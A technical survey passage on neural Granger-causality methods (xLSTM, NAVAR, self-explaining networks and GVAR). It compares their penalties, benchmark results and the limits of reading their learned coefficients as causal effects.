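**xLSTM** (extended LSTM) is a 2024 revision of the LSTM. Its sLSTM variant replaces some of the 0-to-1 gates with exponential ones, which can exceed 1, and adds a running normaliser to keep the values from growing too large. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (Poonia, Divo and colleagues, 2025) uses one sLSTM per series, with 32 hidden units. A matrix mixes the current values of all the series before they enter the sLSTM, and a zero column in that matrix removes a series. All lags share the matrix, so the method, like the cLSTM, gives a summary graph.

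The penalty is new in that it learns a separate strength for each column. Each column w has a coefficient $\alpha_w$, the coefficients for one target sum to 1, and the shrinking step uses the threshold $\gamma\lambda\alpha_w$ in place of $\gamma\lambda$. Training raises the coefficients of columns that are shorter than the weighted average and lowers those of longer columns.

Suppose the two columns again have lengths 0.5 and 0.15, and γλ = 0.4. With equal coefficients of 0.5, both thresholds are 0.2, and the columns shrink to 0.3 and 0, as before. If training has moved the coefficients to 0.2 and 0.8, the thresholds are 0.08 and 0.32, and the columns shrink to 0.42 and 0. The weak series is still removed, but the strong one's column loses only 0.08 of its length instead of 0.2.

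This process can reinforce itself, because a useful series whose column happens to start short gets a higher threshold, which shortens the column further. Poonia and colleagues therefore keep the coefficients equal for the first 1,500 of 13,000 training steps.

Poonia and colleagues present exact zeros as an advantage over the cMLP. They say a cMLP only pushes weights close to zero, so later layers can amplify the weakened signal and the user has to pick a cut-off. This is true of a cMLP trained with Adam, but Tank and colleagues' proximal updates already produced exact zeros. The real difference is the learned coefficients. Exact zeros also don't prevent the surviving columns from being rescaled. Poonia and colleagues' weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training, probably matters more for that.

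The results on Lorenz-96, again with 20 series, are mixed:

| AUROC | F = 10, T = 250 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 | F = 40, T = 250 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.840 | 0.896 | 0.955 |
| KAN (Lin and colleagues) | 0.869 | 0.921 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.871 | 0.957 |
| xLSTM (Poonia and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.711 | 0.880 | 0.914 |

Poonia and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from the original papers, so differences in tuning or grading may explain some of the gaps. The KAN is clearly ahead of the cMLP only at F = 40 with 250 observations, and it is behind in three of the table's other columns. The xLSTM is close to perfect at F = 10, even with 250 observations, where the cMLP scored 0.866. At F = 40, the more chaotic setting, the xLSTM is behind the cMLP at every length. Poonia and colleagues attribute the worst score,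 0.711, to the learned coefficients, because with so little data the early weights don't reliably show which columns should get a high threshold.

So a more powerful forecaster has not reliably produced a better graph here, which fits what Horváth and colleagues saw with the linear VAR.

The conference version of Poonia and colleagues' xLSTM paper (NeurIPS 2025) covers six datasets. Some of the data in this line of work have no known graph. Tank and colleagues ran the cLSTM on motion capture recordings of people exercising, with 54 joint angles and body positions, and found edges in both directions between the right and left knees. Poonia and colleagues used recordings from the same database and found edges from the feet and knees to the arms in running. These edges look sensible, but a wrong edge between two joints that move in rhythm would look sensible too.

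## Additive and self-explaining networks

A fitted cMLP gives a list of edges, but its weights do not show whether series j raises or lowers series i, or whether the effect levels off at high values of j. This is because the first hidden layer mixes the pasts of all the series. Additive and self-explaining networks keep this information visible. An additive network forecasts with a sum of learned terms, one for each input series. A self-explaining network forecasts with a sum of past values, each multiplied by a coefficient that the network recomputes at every time step.

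### NAVAR: one network per source

NAVAR, short for neural additive vector autoregression, keeps the sum of the linear VAR but replaces each block of K coefficients with a learned function. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020), in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*, forecast series i as

$$\hat{x}_{ti} = \beta_i + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_{ij}(x_{t-K,j}, \dots, x_{t-1,j}).$$

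Each source series j has its own network, either an MLP or an LSTM, which reads only the past of j and has p outputs, one for each target. The output $c_{t,ij}$, the value of $f_{ij}$ at time t, is the contribution of j to the forecast of i. A cMLP instead has one network per target, and each network reads every source.

If $f_{ij}$ is constant, j does not Granger-cause i. To get a forecast without j, Bussmann and colleagues drop its contribution from the sum, which avoids training a second network. Granger's comparison would instead refit the model without j, and the refitted model could recover part of the lost signal from other series that resemble j. Dropping the term can therefore make j look more useful than it is.

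The training objective adds a penalty on the contributions to the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i} (x_{ti} - \hat{x}_{ti})^2 + \frac{\lambda}{p} \sum_{i,j} |c_{t,ij}|,$$

plus a small weight decay. With one lag and a linear function, $c_{t,ij} = a\,x_{t-1,j}$, and the penalty averages out to |a| times the mean size of $x_j$, which is the ordinary lasso. With a deep network it has an advantage over a penalty on input weights. Shrinking the first layer and enlarging the last one leaves every contribution unchanged, so the penalty does not change either, and the rescaling loophole of the cMLP is closed.

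The analyst standardises all the series, then scores j → i by the standard deviation of $c_{t,ij}$ over time. A contribution that stays at 2 scores 0, because the constant β could replace it, while one that alternates evenly between −1 and 1 scores 1.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on three simulated series of 4,000 steps, linked by functions such as a cosine, a tanh and an absolute value. The learned curves closely followed the true ones, and the curves for unlinked pairs were nearly flat. In a test with two series, x depended on cos(y₋₃ + y₋₄ + y₋₅) and y on the product x₋₂ · x₋₄, with subscripts counting steps back. The network took eight lags as input. When the researchers masked all inputs beyond a given lag and raised that limit step by step, the score for y → x rose at lags 3, 4 and 5, and the score for x → y rose at lags 2 and 4. A model can therefore give some information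 about delays even without a separate term for each lag.

They then used CauseMe, a web platform with benchmark data for causal discovery. Two of the competing methods, SELVAR and SLARAC, extend the linear VAR and won a 2019 competition on climate data.

| AUROC | Non-linear VAR, 3 series | Non-linear VAR, 20 series | Simulated climate (linear), 40 series | River flow, 12 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
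| NAVAR (MLP) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| SELVAR | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SLARAC | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Plain VAR | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

NAVAR is far ahead of the plain VAR on three of these four datasets. Compared with the best linear method on each dataset, it leads by 0.04 on the larger non-linear system and by 0.01 on the river data, but is well behind on the linear climate data.

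On the five 100-gene networks of DREAM3, NAVAR with LSTMs scored AUROCs of 0.715, 0.682, 0.695, 0.599 and 0.597. The cMLP scored 0.644, 0.568, 0.585, 0.506 and 0.528, in figures Bussmann and colleagues took from an earlier paper. In their table, the linear method SELVAR slightly beats the cMLP on the last two networks (0.516 and 0.534), although they write that all the neural methods consistently beat the linear ones here. They don't report AUPRC, which is more informative than AUROC on networks with so few true edges.

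### What a sum over series cannot represent

The additive form rules out interactions between series. In the earlier example, where x is the product of a and b, NAVAR would give both true edges a score near zero, however much data it had. *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery* had already noted in 2017 that additive models can miss Granger-causal links in this way.

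Bussmann and colleagues accept the restriction, arguing that in practice a series may respond in a complicated way to several lags of one other series, but its dependence on several different series is usually close to a sum. This is an empirical assumption that will hold well in some fields and poorly in others. It fails, for example, for a gene that switches on only when two proteins are present at once.

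### Reading the curve instead of the score

NAVAR learns a whole function for each pair of series and then reduces it to one number. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) tested how much information this loses in *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series*. They simulated three series in which only x affected y, through one of four functions: a straight line, a threshold, a curve that levels off, and a curve that changes direction. Over 15 runs per function, the mean NAVAR scores were 0.626, 0.632, 0.650 and 0.634, with overlapping ranges.

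The experiment's design made this result likely, because the researchers chose four functions of comparable overall strength, which is what a standard deviation measures. The result shows that two equal scores can come from effects with very different practical meaning, but it does not count against using the score to detect edges.

They address this by plotting how the forecast of the target responds to the source. They set all K past values of the source to a fixed number x, recompute the forecast, subtract the original forecast, and average the difference over time. Repeating this for a range of x gives a curve. On the simulated data, the curves had the four correct shapes.

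They then fitted NAVAR with eight lags to 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries over 35 years. Four influences on clean elections had scores of roughly 0.1 or 0.2. The curve for judicial constraints on the government was flat at low values and rose only past a threshold, while the curve for legislative constraints rose early and then levelled off. Some indicators have correlations above 0.9 with each other, so it is hard to know how reliably the network divided the effect among them.

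Kuskova and colleagues also drew separate curves for countries where elections were already poor, middling or good, and they report strong differences between these regimes. But the model allows the curves to differ only by a vertical shift. Because $f_{ij}$ depends only on the past of j, the change in the forecast is $f_{ij}(x, \dots, x)$ minus the contribution from the actual past, and the first term is the same in every regime. An additive model therefore cannot learn a steeper effect of judicial constraints where elections are already clean.

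### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining neural network, or SENN, can represent that kind of dependence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, developed it for classifying images and tables of data, with no thought of time series. They start from linear regression, which people find easy to read because each input has one coefficient and the terms simply add up. Then they let the coefficients depend on the input:

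$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \theta_i(x)\, x_i,$$

where a neural network computes all the $\theta_i(x)$ from the whole of x. The product ab now fits easily. With θ for a equal to b, and θ for b equal to zero, the sum is exactly ab.

The general form has two more parts. Concepts $h_i(x)$ may replace the raw inputs, since a single pixel means little to a person, and a function g may replace the plain sum:

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x) h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x) h_k(x)\big).$$

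The definition requires g to be additively separable and non-decreasing in each argument, the concepts to be few and interpretable, and θ to change little between inputs with similar concept values.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three aims for an explanation and tested each in its own way:

- **Explicitness** means that a person can understand the explanation at once. They judged this by eye, on images of handwritten digits. One learned concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and pushed the network towards the answer 7.
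- **Faithfulness** means that the inputs with high relevance really matter to the prediction. They removed each input by setting its coefficient to zero, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated the fall with the relevance score.
- **Stability** means that similar inputs get similar explanations. They searched the neighbourhood of an input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the input.

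Stability is where the unrestricted form fails. A deep network can choose wildly different coefficients for two nearly identical inputs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without constraints the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their solution is a penalty on the gap between the coefficients and the slope of the function. When the concepts are the raw inputs, it is

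$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x) \big\|.$$

With a single input, the slope of θ(x)x is θ(x) + θ′(x)x, so it differs from the coefficient θ(x) by θ′(x)x. For f(x) = x² with θ(x) = x, the coefficient at x = 3 is 3 but the slope is 6, so the penalty is 3. For f(x) = 2x with θ = 2, the penalty is zero. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network towards coefficients that stay nearly constant around each input, so that the model behaves locally like a linear regression.

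A stronger penalty increases stability but tends to reduce accuracy, though the loss can be small. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest, and on some other data a moderate penalty raised accuracy.

### GVAR: a matrix of coefficients for each lag

Marcinkevičs and Vogt carried this idea over to Granger causality in 2021. Their model, the generalised vector autoregression or GVAR, is

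$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Psi_k(x_{t-k})\, x_{t-k} + e_t.$$

The model is a VAR in which $\Psi_k(x_{t-k})$ replaces the fixed matrix $A^{(k)}$. Each lag k has its own MLP, which takes the p values observed k steps ago and returns a p × p matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the generalised coefficient that multiplies the value of series j in the forecast of series i. The concepts of the SENN are the past values, and the function g is a sum.

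A forecast takes K matrix multiplications. Suppose there are two series and one lag, and the last values were 2 and −1. If the network returns a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.9), the forecast of the first series is 0.5 · 2 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.7, and that of the second is −0.9. The first series contributes nothing to the forecast of the second at this time step, but the network may return a different matrix at the next.

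Each network in GVAR reads only one lag, so the model is additive over lags, whereas NAVAR is additive over series. They fail on different interactions:

| True effect on x | NAVAR | GVAR | cMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b multiplied, both one step ago | No | Yes | Yes |
| a one step ago times a two steps ago | Yes | No | Yes |
| a one step ago times b two steps ago | No | No | Yes |

The interactions in Lorenz-96 are products of values at the same moment, which suits GVAR. GVAR cannot represent the product of values at two different lags that NAVAR recovered in its toy test.

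GVAR also only loosely meets the SENN requirement that explanations be short. With 20 series and five lags, the forecast for each series has 100 coefficients, and the whole system has 2,000 at every time step. That is too many to read directly, so GVAR needs both a penalty that makes most of them small and a way to summarise the rest.

### The three terms of the loss

Marcinkevičs and Vogt train all K networks together on

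$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T-K}\sum_{t} \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}_{\text{forecast error}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{T-K}\sum_{t} R(\Psi_t)}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{T-K-1}\sum_{t} \|\Psi_{t+1} - \Psi_t\|^2}_{\text{smoothing}},$$

where $\Psi_t$ collects the K coefficient matrices that produce the forecast at time t. For R they use a half-and-half mixture of absolute values and squares, the combination that statisticians call the elastic net. As in NAVAR, the penalty acts on numbers that go straight into the forecast. No later layer can amplify a coefficient that the penalty has made small.

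The smoothing term replaces the SENN gradient penalty. For 20 series and five lags, the gradient penalty would need 2,000 derivatives at every time step, and training would then have to differentiate those derivatives. The smoothing term only requires subtracting matrices the model has already computed. Consecutive time points often have similar inputs, so the term uses the stability of coefficients over time as a proxy for their stability around each input.

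This substitution works well only when the series move slowly between observations. In the earlier example of the product ab, the coefficient of a is b. If b has variance 1 and its successive values are independent, its squared change from one step to the next averages 2. If successive values have a correlation of 0.95, the average is 0.1. The smoothing penalty for the same effect is therefore 20 times larger when the values are independent. The gradient penalty does not depend on the order of the observations.

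The smoothing term also does not tie the coefficients to the slope of the function, whereas the gradient penalty does. Separately, the resulting coefficients may not describe effects reliably, since more than one set of them can give the same forecast.

If γ is large enough to make the smoothing term zero, $\Psi_{t+1} = \Psi_t$ at every step, so each matrix is constant over the training data and the model is a linear VAR with an elastic-net penalty. The networks might still vary at inputs that never occurred in training. An analyst can therefore use γ to move gradually from the linear model to a flexible one, while λ controls how many effects remain in the model. The cMLP does not offer such a direct way to control non-linearity.

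The gradient penalty has a slightly different limit. The function |x| has a coefficient of 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. This coefficient equals the slope, so the gradient penalty is zero away from x = 0, but the smoothing term is positive each time the series crosses zero.

### From many coefficients to one score

The score takes absolute values, then the median over time, then the maximum over lags:

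$$S_{ij} = \max_{1 \le k \le K} \; \operatorname*{median}_{t} \; \big| \Psi_k(x_t)_{ij} \big|.$$

Suppose the coefficients for one pair over five time steps are 0.9, −0.8, 1.0, −0.7 and 0.9 at lag 1, and 0, 0.1, 2.5, 0 and −0.1 at lag 2. The median absolute values are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is the larger of these, 0.9. Taking absolute values first keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling, and the size of the 2.5 spike does not affect the median. In the product example, if b is drawn from a standard normal distribution and acts as the coefficient of a, the score of a would be about 0.67, whereas a linear VAR gives zero.

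The median can miss edges, because under Granger's definition an edge exists even if j matters only occasionally. If a coefficient is 2 in 40% of time steps and 0 in the rest, its median is 0 and the edge disappears. An analyst who expects occasional effects, such as a gene that acts only under stress, could use a higher percentile. *Shapley Regularized Neural Granger Causality*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more broadly that simple local measures extract only part of what a network has learned and may miss global dependencies.

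Marcinkevičs and Vogt use an inconsistent index order, which matters to anyone implementing their method. They define entry (i, j) of Ψ as the effect of series j on series i, but they describe $S_{ij}$, which they compute from that same entry, as the effect of i on j. One of the two matrices has to be transposed before it is compared with a true graph.

This error would be easy to overlook on Lorenz-96, where the links between direct neighbours run both ways. If a method found the graph perfectly and the analyst then reversed every arrow, 40 of the 60 edges would still be right. Balanced accuracy would be 0.80, which could pass for the result of a mediocre method.

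### The 2021 experiments

Marcinkevičs and Vogt compared GVAR with a linear VAR, the cMLP, the cLSTM and other neural methods on Lorenz-96, using 20 series, 500 observations and five simulated datasets for each value of F.

| AUROC | F = 10 | F = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR | 0.940 | 0.745 |
| cMLP | 0.963 | 0.979 |
| GVAR | 0.997 | 0.970 |

The linear VAR does well only at F = 10. At F = 40, the cMLP ranks edges slightly better than GVAR, but GVAR has the better combination of accuracy and balanced accuracy once the scores are converted into a graph where each edge is either present or absent.

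Marcinkevičs and Vogt chose each method's settings by comparing its results with the true graph. This is fair between methods if each gets a similar search, but a scientist with real data has no true graph, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The choice of settings matters a good deal. Tank and colleagues reported 0.896 for the cMLP at the same F and length, and the difference from 0.979 is much larger than the gap between the cMLP and GVAR. NAVAR's settings on DREAM3 were chosen by forecast error on held-out data, which can be computed without the true graph.

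The main attraction of GVAR is that its coefficients have signs. To test them, Marcinkevičs and Vogt simulated a Lotka–Volterra system, a standard model of predators and prey, with 10 species of each. The number of prey $x_i$ and the number of predators $y_j$ follow

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha x_i - \beta x_i \sum_{j} y_j - \eta x_i^2, \qquad \frac{dy_j}{dt} = \delta y_j \sum_{i} x_i - \rho y_j,$$

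where each sum runs only over the species that the animal meets as hunter or hunted, and all five constants are positive. More prey means more predators later, and more predators means fewer prey. (A figure caption in the paper disagrees with the main text about the sign of the predators' effect, but the equations make it negative.) The series had 2,000 observations and the models used one lag.

GVAR found the links and inferred their signs better than the other methods. The cMLP's input weights also carried information about the signs, although the method was not designed to infer them. With tanh units, the input weights alone are not guaranteed to show the sign of an effect, because reversing the signs of a hidden unit's input weights, bias and output weight leaves the forecast unchanged. The sign depends on the input and output weights together.

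The test was easier for GVAR in one respect, because populations are never negative and so every effect in the system keeps the same sign. A median sign describes such an effect well, but not one that is positive in some states and negative in others. For an effect that changes sign, the analyst has to plot GVAR's coefficients against time or the state of the system.

### Later tests by other groups

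Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared their new method with GVAR and other methods in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*. They took the older methods' settings from earlier papers. Their data included Lorenz-96 with 40 series and 1,000 observations; DREAM4, the successor to DREAM3, with 100 genes and 210 time points per network; and CausalTime, a set of realistic generated series on air quality, traffic and medicine, each 19,200 steps long.

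| | GVAR | cMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, F = 10, AUROC | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40, AUROC | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| DREAM4, range over five networks, AUROC | 0.554–0.662 | 0.509–0.652 |
| DREAM4, range over five networks, AUPRC | 0.054–0.103 | 0.015–0.025 |
| CausalTime air quality, AUROC | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| CausalTime traffic, AUROC | 0.536 | 0.551 |
| CausalTime medical, AUROC | 0.688 | 0.574 |

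The Lorenz-96 results confirm those of 2021, with GVAR and the cMLP again almost level. On CausalTime they are level on two of the three sets, and both are weak there. On DREAM4, GVAR has a clear advantage by AUPRC, the stricter measure. Only about 2% of the possible edges in those networks are true, so chance AUPRC is about 0.02. The cMLP is near chance, while GVAR is two to six times higher. GVAR's AUPRC is still below 0.11, so most of the gene links it listed would be wrong.

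On two industrial datasets, GVAR proposed many false edges. The first came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used model of a chemical plant, here with 31 variables and 1,499 observations. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 0.020 and a recall of 0.107 for GVAR, which imply that it proposed about 150 edges and found 3 of the 28 true ones. The cMLP proposed about 21 and found 6. (The F1 score printed for GVAR, 0.100, does not fit its precision and recall, which give about 0.03.) On the second dataset, sensor readings from a food factory, GVAR had a precision of 0.27, but it found more of the true edges than the cMLP did and had the better F1 score, 0.349 against 0.254. On a small distillation process with 8 variables, the cMLP had the better F1 score, 0.743 against 0.579.

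Some of this may come from tuning. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, object that GVAR has many settings to choose, including the strengths of both penalties, which interact. The smoothing term heavily penalizes a coefficient that varies strongly with the state of the system, even when the sparsity term alone would not remove it. A low λ leaves many small coefficients that a cutoff must then remove.

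The elastic net and ordinary gradient training do not produce exact zeros in GVAR, so the final graph always depends on that cutoff. Marcinkevičs and Vogt train a second model on the time-reversed series and choose the cutoff at which the two graphs agree best.

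## What the coefficients of a self-explaining network do and do not show

Suppose a fitted GVAR gives the link from a predator to its prey a coefficient of about −0.4 at most time steps. To conclude from this that predators reduce the number of prey, a reader must accept three claims. The coefficients must describe the fitted model, so that raising the predator series would lower the model's forecast for the prey. The model must describe the predictive dependence in the data. Finally, that dependence must be causal, which it may not be if an unrecorded series, such as the weather, drives both populations. *Causal-INSIGHT* (Redden, Wang and Li, 2026) makes a similar distinction for trained forecasting networks. It measures what a network relies on and does not claim to identify the causal graph behind the data without further assumptions.

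The first claim still needs a test, even though GVAR multiplies each past value by its coefficient and adds up the results. This guarantees only that the contributions sum to the forecast. The coefficients alone don't show how the forecast would change if a past value changed, because they would change too.

### A coefficient is not a slope

A self-explaining network can represent the single-series forecast f(x) = x(1 − x), which rises up to x = 0.5 and then falls, as θ(x)·x with θ(x) = 1 − x. At x = 0.8 the coefficient is 0.2, which suggests that a higher x would raise the forecast. But the slope of the forecast, 1 − 2x, is −0.6 there, and raising x to 0.9 lowers the forecast from 0.16 to 0.09.

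Plotting the coefficient over time would not reveal the problem. If the series stays between 0.6 and 0.9, the coefficient is positive and the slope is negative at every time step.

With one input, the coefficient is the average slope between zero and the current value, so it depends on where zero is. For example, the function x − x² has the coefficient 1 − x, which is 0.2 at x = 0.8. If an analyst centres the series by subtracting 0.5, the same function becomes 0.25 − z², where z = x − 0.5. A model with an intercept of 0.25 then has the coefficient −z, so centring changes the coefficient at the same data point from 0.2 to −0.3.

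*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Toni, 2022) calls a score qualitatively faithful if its sign matches the true direction of the input's effect on the model, and proves that every such score has the same sign as the gradient. The theorem concerns differentiable classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to a forecast, and by this standard the coefficient of 0.2 is unfaithful.

For GVAR, let v be the column of values observed k steps ago. The slope of the forecast of series i with respect to series j at that lag is

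$$\Psi_k(v)_{ij} + \sum_{m} \frac{\partial \Psi_k(v)_{im}}{\partial v_j}\, v_m .$$

The generalised coefficient is only the first term. The second term sums the effects of a change in series j on all the coefficients in the row, including those of other series. In the example, the two terms are 0.2 and −0.8.

The original SENN penalty measures the size of this second term, so it would be 0.8 here. GVAR replaced it with the smoothing term, which is tiny here. If x moves from 0.80 to 0.81 in one step, the coefficient changes by 0.01 and the squared change is 0.0001. A slowly moving series can therefore keep a coefficient with the wrong sign with almost no smoothing penalty.

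### One forecast, many sets of coefficients

A product raises a different problem. For any number a,

$$x_1 x_2 = (a\,x_2)\,x_1 + \big((1-a)\,x_1\big)\,x_2 ,$$

so a self-explaining network can credit the product to either input in any proportion. Suppose x₁ varies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 0.5. This table shows four splits at the midpoint, x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0.25, with GVAR's elastic-net penalty for each:

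| Share a | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |

All four rows give the same forecast, 0.625. The last row has the lowest penalty, and the same is true throughout these ranges, because the penalty grows with the size of a coefficient and the input with larger values needs a smaller coefficient to make the same contribution. Without the smoothing term, the model that makes these forecasts with the lowest penalty therefore gives x₂ a coefficient of exactly zero at every time step, so x₂'s edge score is zero.

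The slope of the forecast with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is always at least 2. If the two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed over their ranges, x₂ alone accounts for about 95% of the variance of the product x₁x₂, and x₁ alone for about 4%. GVAR's score would nevertheless keep the edge from x₁ and lose the one from x₂.

Standardising both series would remove this case, but it can create false edges. Suppose the forecast is z₂, and an unrelated series z₁ is 2 when z₂ is 0.5. The correct coefficients are 0 for z₁ and 1 for z₂, with a penalty of 1, but coefficients of 0.25 and 0 give the same forecast with a penalty of 0.16. Without smoothing, the model can lower its sparsity penalty by crediting an unrelated series whenever that series is further from zero than z₂.

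The smoothing penalty helps here because it is zero for the right coefficients, which are constant, but not for the ratio z₂/z₁, which jumps around. This may partly explain why smoothing improved the results when Marcinkevičs and Vogt varied the strengths of the sparsity and smoothing penalties. On the simulated fMRI data, both penalties helped considerably. On Lorenz-96 at F = 40, sparsity mattered most and moderate smoothing helped.

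Smoothing also changes the product example. If it were the only penalty and both series were equally autocorrelated, the best fixed share would be a = 0.8, the third row of the table. The edge from x₂ would then reappear, with a coefficient of about 0.5 where the slope is about 2.5. So the size of a coefficient depends on the two penalty strengths as well as on the function the model has learned.

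SENN's gradient penalty cannot fully solve this problem. The product x₁x₂ has slope x₂ in the first input and x₁ in the second. Using these slopes as coefficients would give a forecast of 2x₁x₂, twice the correct value. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, the coefficients can equal the slopes everywhere only if doubling all the inputs doubles the forecast, apart from a constant. This holds for linear functions, but doubling both inputs quadruples their product. When series interact, the penalty can therefore only trade accuracy against readable coefficients, and interactions are the main reason to prefer GVAR to an additive model.

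The same difficulty arises outside time series. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that computing contributions in a separate structure does not make them meaningful. Without explicit constraints, the contributions may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between inputs. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) adds a penalty to networks that generate a new set of regression weights for each row of a data table. The penalty forces these weights to agree with local variation in the training data.

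### Products across lags

GVAR's additivity over lags also limits what its coefficients can show. Suppose

$$x_t = a_{t-1}\, b_{t-2} + e_t ,$$

where a and b are independent of each other and over time, with mean 0 and variance 1. No network in GVAR reads both factors. The best GVAR forecast is zero, and so are all the coefficients. They describe the fitted model correctly, but the model has missed both edges, so it is the second claim that fails.

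If b has mean 2, the best GVAR forecast is twice the value of a one step back. An analyst would see a constant coefficient of 2 for a and a coefficient of zero for b. But the true effect of a is the value of b two steps back, which keeps changing and is occasionally negative.

The problem is smaller when the series change slowly. Suppose the mean is zero again and successive values of b have a correlation of 0.95. The lag-1 network takes a and b from one step ago as inputs, and 0.95 times their product explains about 90% of the variance of the true product. GVAR can then forecast well, but it assigns b's effect to lag 1 instead of lag 2. It may also attribute the whole product to a, as in the previous example.

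### When the signs are right

Marcinkevičs and Vogt define the sign of an effect by the true function $g_i$, not by the coefficients. Series j has a positive effect on series i if $g_i$ increases in every past value of j, and a negative effect if it decreases in every one. They point out that an effect may be neither, for instance if j pushes i up at one delay and down at another, or if the direction depends on a third series. By this definition, the effect in x(1 − x) has no sign over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the series stays between 0.5 and 1, the effect is negative even though the coefficient is positive.

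A GVAR coefficient has the right sign when the second term of the slope formula is too small to reverse the first. In a linear model the second term is zero. It can also be zero for a product of two series, if the fitted model represents the product as a coefficient on the right one. In the Lotka–Volterra system, the equation for the prey x contains the term −βxy, where y is a predator. If the coefficient on y is −βx, it equals the slope with respect to y, and it is never positive because populations cannot be negative.

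GVAR could also have written the term as (−βy)·x and hidden the predator's effect in the prey's coefficient on its own past. Marcinkevičs and Vogt ignore self-effects when they grade a graph, so this would have looked like a missing edge. In their simulations, GVAR's coefficients for predators were consistently negative. The table gives the balanced accuracy for finding positive and negative effects, on Lotka–Volterra and on a simulated linear system with four series:

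| | Lotka–Volterra, positive | Lotka–Volterra, negative | Linear, positive | Linear, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVAR | 0.932 | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.928 |
| cMLP | 0.889 | 0.846 | 0.761 | 0.746 |
| Linear VAR | 0.845 | 0.781 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| cLSTM | 0.491 | 0.604 | not tested | not tested |

These results are the best evidence in GVAR's favour. Marcinkevičs and Vogt attribute them to GVAR's restricted structure, which connects each coefficient directly to the forecast. Despite this restriction, GVAR finds edges about as well as the sparse-input networks. Its two penalties also push the model towards few nonzero coefficients that change little over time, which rules out many of the stranger ways to split a forecast among the coefficients.

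But the linear system is as easy a case as Lotka–Volterra, because every effect in it keeps one sign. The models also used a single lag, so signs could not conflict across lags. The only term in the Lotka–Volterra equations that curves like x(1 − x) is −ηx², a self-effect that is not graded, and η was only 0.0000275. The tests therefore show that GVAR finds the sign of a steady effect that keeps one sign, but they do not cover cases where a coefficient and a slope are likely to disagree.

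The sizes of the coefficients are less reliable than their signs. On held-out data from Lorenz-96 at F = 10, GVAR ranked the edges best, but its forecast error was 0.572, compared with 0.378 for the linear VAR and 0.336 for the cMLP. At F = 40 its error was 1.005. If the series were standardised, as seems likely from the published errors, always forecasting the mean would have done equally well. A model that forecasts this poorly can still identify the right series, but we cannot use its coefficients to measure how strongly one series depends on another.

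### Tests of stability and faithfulness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test faithfulness by zeroing one coefficient at a time. They consider this more reliable than deleting parts of the input, which requires an arbitrary replacement value. But the test is partly circular, because in a model that adds up coefficients times inputs, zeroing one coefficient always changes the sum by exactly that input's contribution. In the product example, x₂ has a coefficient of zero, so zeroing that coefficient changes nothing and the explanation passes, even though changing x₂ itself would change the forecast a great deal.

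A stability test that looks only at the coefficients can miss changes in the concepts. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, trained a SENN with 12 learned concepts on handwritten digits. They then altered images slightly, for example to make the concepts for a 9 resemble those for a 2 while the network still recognised a 9. Across the test set, the concepts of an altered image were often closer to those of an image of another digit than the concepts of unaltered images of the same digit were to each other. The alterations hardly changed the coefficients.

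They also attacked a network whose coefficients are fixed after training, making it perfectly stable by the same measure, and its explanations changed too. GVAR uses the raw past values as its concepts, so it has no concept-learning stage to attack. The experiment matters here mainly because it shows that stable coefficients are not enough to make an explanation reliable.

Later tests also compared explanations with random ones. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, and return part of the graph as the explanation. They fed only that part back into the network and measured how far the predicted probabilities shifted, on a scale from 0 (no shift) to 1. They then did the same with a random part of equal size.

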